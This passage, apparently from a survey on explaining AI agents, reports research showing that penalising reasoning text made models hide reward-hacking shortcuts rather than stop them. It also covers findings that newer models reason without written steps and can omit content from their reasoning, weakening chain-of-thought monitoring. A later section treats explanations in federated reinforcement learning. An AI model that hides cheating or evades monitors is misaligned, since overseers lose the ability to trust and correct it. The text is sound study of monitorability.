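| Works honestly | 0.3 |
| Takes the shortcut and writes about it | 0.2 |
| Takes the shortcut and doesn't write about it | 1.0 |

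With the penalty, honest work scores higher than an openly described shortcut, but an unmentioned shortcut scores highest. *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), a Japanese popular-science article from 科学なるほど新聞, reports that OpenAI's researchers observed this in 2025. Penalising the reasoning text reduced cheating but did not end it, and the cheating no longer appeared in the text. The researchers advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning during training. Chua and Evans's experiment suggests a milder version of the effect, in which reward models, networks that score responses in place of a person, also make responses less faithful.

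Developers have to choose between reasoning that looks clean and reasoning that is useful as an explanation. Heatmaps don't pose this problem unless someone trains the network on its own heatmaps.

### Newer models need the text less

METR's reply holds only if the task requires written reasoning, and newer models can do more without it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

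AISI measured how difficult a mathematics problem models can solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings by 凤凰网科技. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. A clue that required written reasoning in METR's 2025 tests may therefore not require it now, and a figure like three in 21,272 may not carry over to newer models.

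Models have also gained control over what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that the leading models of the time had little such control. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at following an instruction to leave certain content out of their reasoning, though they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. This shows what models can do when told to, but AISI has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use.

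*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenAI's own training methods. Better text prediction and some architecture changes appear to improve a model's ability to reason without written steps, and reinforcement learning can increase its control over its text. Pachocki and colleagues call the measures of these two abilities imperfect, but expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

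The text is still worth reading, especially for long tasks, but researchers have to check its value as an explanation again for each new model. Circuit tracing can sometimes show what the text leaves out. Barez and colleagues cite a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of lookup of approximate sums, then described the school method of carrying the one.

### One shared policy, different reasons

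In federated reinforcement learning, clients such as vehicles, robots or phones each learn by acting in their own surroundings, and a server combines their updates into one policy. The clients of a federated classifier differ only in their data, but here client $k$ may have its own transition probabilities $p_k$ and rewards $r_k$. The server typically looks for the policy that performs best on average across clients.

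Suppose three delivery vans approach a junction that looks the same to their sensors, and can slow down or keep their speed. The table shows what slowing down gains or loses in each place, by type of reward:

| Place | Progress | Crash | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1 | +4 | 0 | +3 |
| Hill town | −1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Suburb | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Average | −1.33 | +1.33 | +0.67 | +0.67 |

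The average is positive, so the shared policy is to slow down everywhere. This prevents crashes in the city and saves fuel in the hill town. It has no local benefit in the suburb, where the van slows down only because of conditions in places it has never visited. A shared value function would offer only the average row, which is wrong for all three. This assumes that the server averages tables of values; averaging the weights of neural networks gives a less predictable mixture. Jin and colleagues proved in 2022 that averaging across different environments settles on a policy, but one that falls short of the best by an amount that depends on how much the environments differ.

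An explanation of such an agent therefore has to be identified as one of behaviour or of outcomes, in Beechey and colleagues' terms. The vans can share an explanation of behaviour, because they have the same policy and can agree on the same background data, but not one of outcomes, which depend on $p_k$ and $r_k$. Explanation drift between the vans would be correct in explanations of outcomes, and forcing them to agree would hide the suburb's problem. The suburb's operator could find the problem by replaying the junction in a local simulator with the other action. The server could do this only if it had a simulator for every place.

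Tracing an action to past experience also becomes harder. Each client uses the shared policy to collect its next data, so in every later round a near-crash in the city can change what the suburban van does and therefore what it learns from. Liu and colleagues' estimates of such effects were weak even for a single robot whose records were all available.

### How thin the evidence is

Very little research has tested explanations of federated agents. The study with the closest title, by Rjoub, Bentahar and Wahab (2022), is about autonomous driving. When a vehicle new to an area asks for help planning its path, a nearby server has other vehicles train a shared model that predicts trajectories and speeds. An explanation method scores how much the features from each vehicle contribute, the server turns the scores into a measure of trust, and a reinforcement learning agent uses that measure to choose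 which vehicles take part. The researchers report better performance than with two other selection methods.

This work combines deep learning, reinforcement learning and federated learning, but it uses the explanations to select participants. Better predictions don't show that the scores are faithful, or that anyone could use them to understand why a car braked. A 2023 follow-up used LIME for much the same purpose, to choose vehicles for a single round of federated learning.

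Evidence from neighbouring fields fills only part of the gap. The comparisons of federated with centralised explanations used models that make predictions but don't take actions. Boggess and colleagues studied agents that do take actions, but those agents worked as a team on shared tasks rather than in separate environments with separate rewards.

Researchers could run a first test in simulation with existing methods. They would give each client a known environment and reward, train one shared policy, and check whether the explanation at each client identifies what the action achieves there. They would also need centrally trained policies for comparison. Until someone does this, claims that a federated agent is explainable rest on results for classifiers and single agents.
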